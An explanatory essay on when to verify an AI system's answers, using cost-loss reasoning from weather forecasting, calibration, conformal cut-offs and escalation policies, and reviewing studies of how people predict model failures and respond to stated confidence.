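Suppose checking an AI system's answer costs C dollars, an undetected error costs L dollars, and the answer has probability p of being wrong. Skipping the check costs pL on average, so checking is cheaper when p is greater than C/L. If a check costs $3 and an undetected error costs $20, the threshold is 3/20, or 0.15. Skipping the check costs $2 on average when the chance of failure is 10%, and $6 when it is 30%.

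A calibration error does harm only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the user's threshold for checking. If the forecast is 5% when the true chance of failure is 20%, the user doesn't check the answer and has an expected loss of 4 instead of 3. If the forecast is 20% when the true chance is 5%, the user checks and loses 3 instead of an expected 1. A forecast of 40% when the true chance is 80% does no harm, because the user checks either way.

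The rule assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only 60% of them, the threshold rises to 3/(0.6 × 20), or 0.25.

In weather-sensitive businesses, the ratio C/L is often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. If the cost of checking an AI answer is similarly low relative to the loss from an undetected error, users need accurate forecasts mainly for answers with a failure chance of about 1% to 13%.

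Users with different ratios also need different thresholds, so a single "reliable" or "unreliable" label can't suit them all. Richardson compared ECMWF's single forecast of rain five days ahead with the probabilities from its ensemble. With the single forecast, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a different threshold.

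Richardson calls this share of the possible saving the forecast's value. Always acting and never acting need no forecast, and the baseline is whichever of the two costs less. The table applies the calculation, with C = 3 and L = 20, to the ten queries from the first section, four of which the system got wrong.

| Forecaster | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
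| Perfect | 4 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Informed | 8 | 0 | 24 | 0.33 |
| Base-rate | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 4 | 80 | −2.8 |

The overconfident forecaster never puts the chance of failure above 10%, so the user checks nothing and does much worse than if they had ignored the forecasts and checked everything.

The Brier skill score equals the average value over users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it can understate a forecast's value to users with low ratios. For heavy rain, which occurred in about 2% of cases, ECMWF's probabilities had a Brier skill score of 0.06, yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the possible saving. A failure forecast for a very accurate AI system could have a similarly low Brier skill score and still be useful.

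### When good ranking is enough

A team with time to check only four of the ten answers needs only a ranking of the queries, as does an accuracy-rejection curve. The informed and overconfident forecasters rank the queries in the same order, so the team would check the same four answers with either forecaster, and those include three of the four errors.

A cost threshold compares each forecast with a number set independently of the forecasts, such as 0.15, so the forecasts must be well calibrated. The benefit is that the number of checks can vary with the difficulty of the queries. A team that always checks 40% of its answers will waste effort when the queries are easy and miss errors when they are hard.

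### Recalibrating on recent cases

If 80 of the last 400 answers given a 5% chance of failure were wrong, an operator can recalibrate the forecaster by relabelling 5% as 20%. Richardson recommends this kind of relabelling for weather forecasts, so that users can take the probabilities at face value.

With 400 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points, small enough to show that the true rate is above a threshold of 15%. With 25 cases, it would be about 16 points. Fitting a smooth curve through all the forecasts takes fewer cases than correcting each stated value separately, but the curve may have the wrong shape.

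An operator who checks only the answers forecast as likely to be wrong never learns how often the others are wrong. To keep the low failure forecasts calibrated, the operator also needs to check a random sample of the answers that would otherwise go through unchecked.

Even after recalibration, a failure forecast of 20% is only an average, and may cover some queries that fail 5% of the time and others that fail 35%.

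### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past cases to set a cut-off with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the forecasts are. Suppose an operator wants to check at least 90% of wrong answers and has the failure probabilities that the forecaster gave to 99 past wrong answers. The operator takes the tenth lowest of these probabilities as the cut-off and checks every new answer whose forecast is at or above it.

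The argument depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It goes unchecked only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a 10% chance.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many right answers the operator has to check. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. About ten of the wrong answers will go unchecked. If the forecasts are random, only about 90 of the 900 right answers will also go unchecked. The operator then checks about 900 answers, and about one in ten of the unchecked answers is wrong. A good forecaster might leave 800 right answers unchecked, which would lower the error rate among unchecked answers to about 1.2%.

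The 90% is also an average over all wrong answers. Suppose three-quarters of them are in arithmetic and the rest are about law, and the checks catch all of the arithmetic errors but only 60% of the legal ones. The overall rate is still the promised 90% (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6), but a user with a legal question has much less protection. A separate cut-off for law would fix this example, but it would need its own record of legal failures, and no record is long enough to provide a separate group for every possible query.

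The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of failures the operator might have recorded. A different set of 99 failures would give a different cut-off, and in about two-thirds of such sets the true share of errors missed would be between 7% and 13%.

If the inputs change, the next wrong answer no longer comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the example, if legal questions come to make up half of all wrong answers, the checks catch only 80% of errors, even though neither the system nor the cut-off has changed. An update to the model can have the same effect. Recalibrated probabilities fail for the same reason. Some methods move the cut-off after each new outcome, which restores the average in the long run but doesn't protect users during the change. Collecting a new record of failures also takes time. If a system is right 98%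 of the time, finding 99 failures means marking about 5,000 answers.

### Warn, escalate or decline

The next table compares the expected costs of five responses to a risky answer, including checking it, when an undetected error costs 20. The other figures are invented for illustration. A human check costs 3 and corrects every error. A stronger model costs 0.5, corrects 60% of the first model's errors and introduces none of its own. Declining costs 5 because the user gets no answer. A warning leads half of users to pay for the human check.

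| Response | 2% chance of failure | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer unchecked | 0.4 | 4 | 12 |
| Show a warning | 1.7 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Use the stronger model | 0.7 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Ask a person | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With these costs, the best policy is to give the answer when the chance of failure is below about 4%, use the stronger model between 4% and 31%, and ask a person above 31%. Declining is worthwhile only if no person is available and the chance of failure is above 56%. The stronger model may fail on many of the same queries as the first, which would make it less useful than the table indicates.

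The warning row uses a formula by Roulston and Smith, from *The boy who cried wolf*. If a share q of people act on a warning, its expected cost is

qC + (1 − q)pL.

The value of a warning that an AI system may fail depends on how many users heed it and check the answer. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, as did about two-thirds of residents in some low-lying parts of New York before Superstorm Sandy in 2012. One explanation LeClerc considers is that heeding a warning means accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible larger one, and people tend to gamble when both options are losses.

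False alarms may make this worse. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that warns users when the chance of failure exceeds 15% will sometimes flag answers that have an 84% chance of being right. Users who repeatedly see warnings on answers that turn out to be right may stop checking, even though every warning was justified.

The gains from probe-guided routing and from rejecting risky queries come from benchmarks, where nobody can ignore a warning, rather than from field trials. They don't show how much an operator would save in daily use.

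### How well people predict failures on their own

A user without a failure forecast has to guess when a model will fail. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) turns this guessing into an online game. Players see a question and state the probability that GPT-4, as first released, answered it correctly. They are scored by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a player who always says 50% scores 0.69.

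Carlini's results page gives players' average loss on each of 28 questions. The mean is 1.40, about twice the loss from always saying 50%. Players' average loss was lower than that of always saying 50% on only two questions, one about the capital of France and one about integration by parts. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a minority of overconfident players could account for much of the high average. The questions may also be unusually hard to predict, since Carlini asks visitors to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses.

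People also generalise from what they have seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this from an online survey. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. They revised it more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

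Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate these judgements and compared its estimates with the results of eight models. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, the weakest model. For users who require 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca.

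The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the gap of 0.013 comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they overrated weak and strong models by similar amounts. Llama-2-70B showed why prediction is hard when it correctly tracked players' positions after a series of swaps in a football match but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

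Teaching can help people decide when to use a model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use a model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then repeated the questions. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations. However, the study had no untaught group for comparison, and most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

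The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 0.13 to 0.87 on global facts but fell from 0.64 to 0.12 on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. An earlier study by Mozannar and others found that such teaching didn't make people's final answers more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can recognise that the model will get a question wrong and still not know the answer.

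### How explanations and stated confidence change trust

Reading the model's answer helps people predict failure much less than it helps an automatic predictor. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with an explanation for each, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations.

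| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Users who ask easier questions in everyday use would be right to trust the models more often.

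The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Their estimates were lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the statement of certainty.

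Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed existing data, keeping only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" always went with low token probabilities. Both the calibration and the discrimination of people's estimates improved. But people didn't receive matched wording throughout, so the result doesn't show whether users would learn to rely on the wording over time. Matching wording to confidence also requires a reliable confidence signal, because an agent that overestimates its chance of success would pass that error on to users.

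More recent studies have also found that explanations raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

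Stated certainty has a more consistent effect, though not always a large one. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. Their confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so leaving uncertainty out also influences them.

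Research on weather forecasts is more encouraging about giving people numerical probabilities. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a systematic review, concludes that ordinary people can understand probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities generally improve decisions. LeClerc's laboratory experiments found the same for non-experts making hypothetical decisions about weather and climate, although some ways of expressing uncertainty worked better than others. Weather forecasts have an advantage here because people soon find out whether it rained, whereas someone who asks an AI system a factual question may never learn that the answer was wrong.

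### Could a visible filter make users careless?

If a system marks some answers as risky, users may assume that the unmarked ones are safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that their own proposal may lead users to confuse increased safety with absolute safety. They argue that good design and user education can limit the problem and that the benefits outweigh it, but they offer no data. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues argue that human supervisors provide a "false sense of security" if they can't tell when to step in.

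A filter does net harm if it catches too few errors to make up for users checking the remaining answers less carefully. Suppose a programmer finds half of all bad repairs without a filter, then starts using one that lets through 72% of them, as the approval rule would have done in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. The programmer now has to find at least 31% of the bad repairs that get through, or more will go undetected than before. A filter that caught 70% of bad repairs would reduce the number that go undetected even if the programmer stopped checking altogether.

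Some of Steyvers and colleagues' results support the objection. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of responses to multiple-choice questions, and longer explanations made them more confident without good reason. But following the model was often sensible for people who didn't know the subject. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

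The evidence against the objection is that people lower their trust when a model expresses doubt, and make better decisions about the weather when given probabilities. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust. If a modest admission of doubt makes a system seem honest, users could become less careful with answers that carry no warning.

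None of these experiments measured whether a filter changes how carefully people check unmarked answers. An operator could measure this by planting known errors among the unmarked answers, in a setting where they can do no harm, and comparing how many of the errors users catch before and after the filter is switched on.
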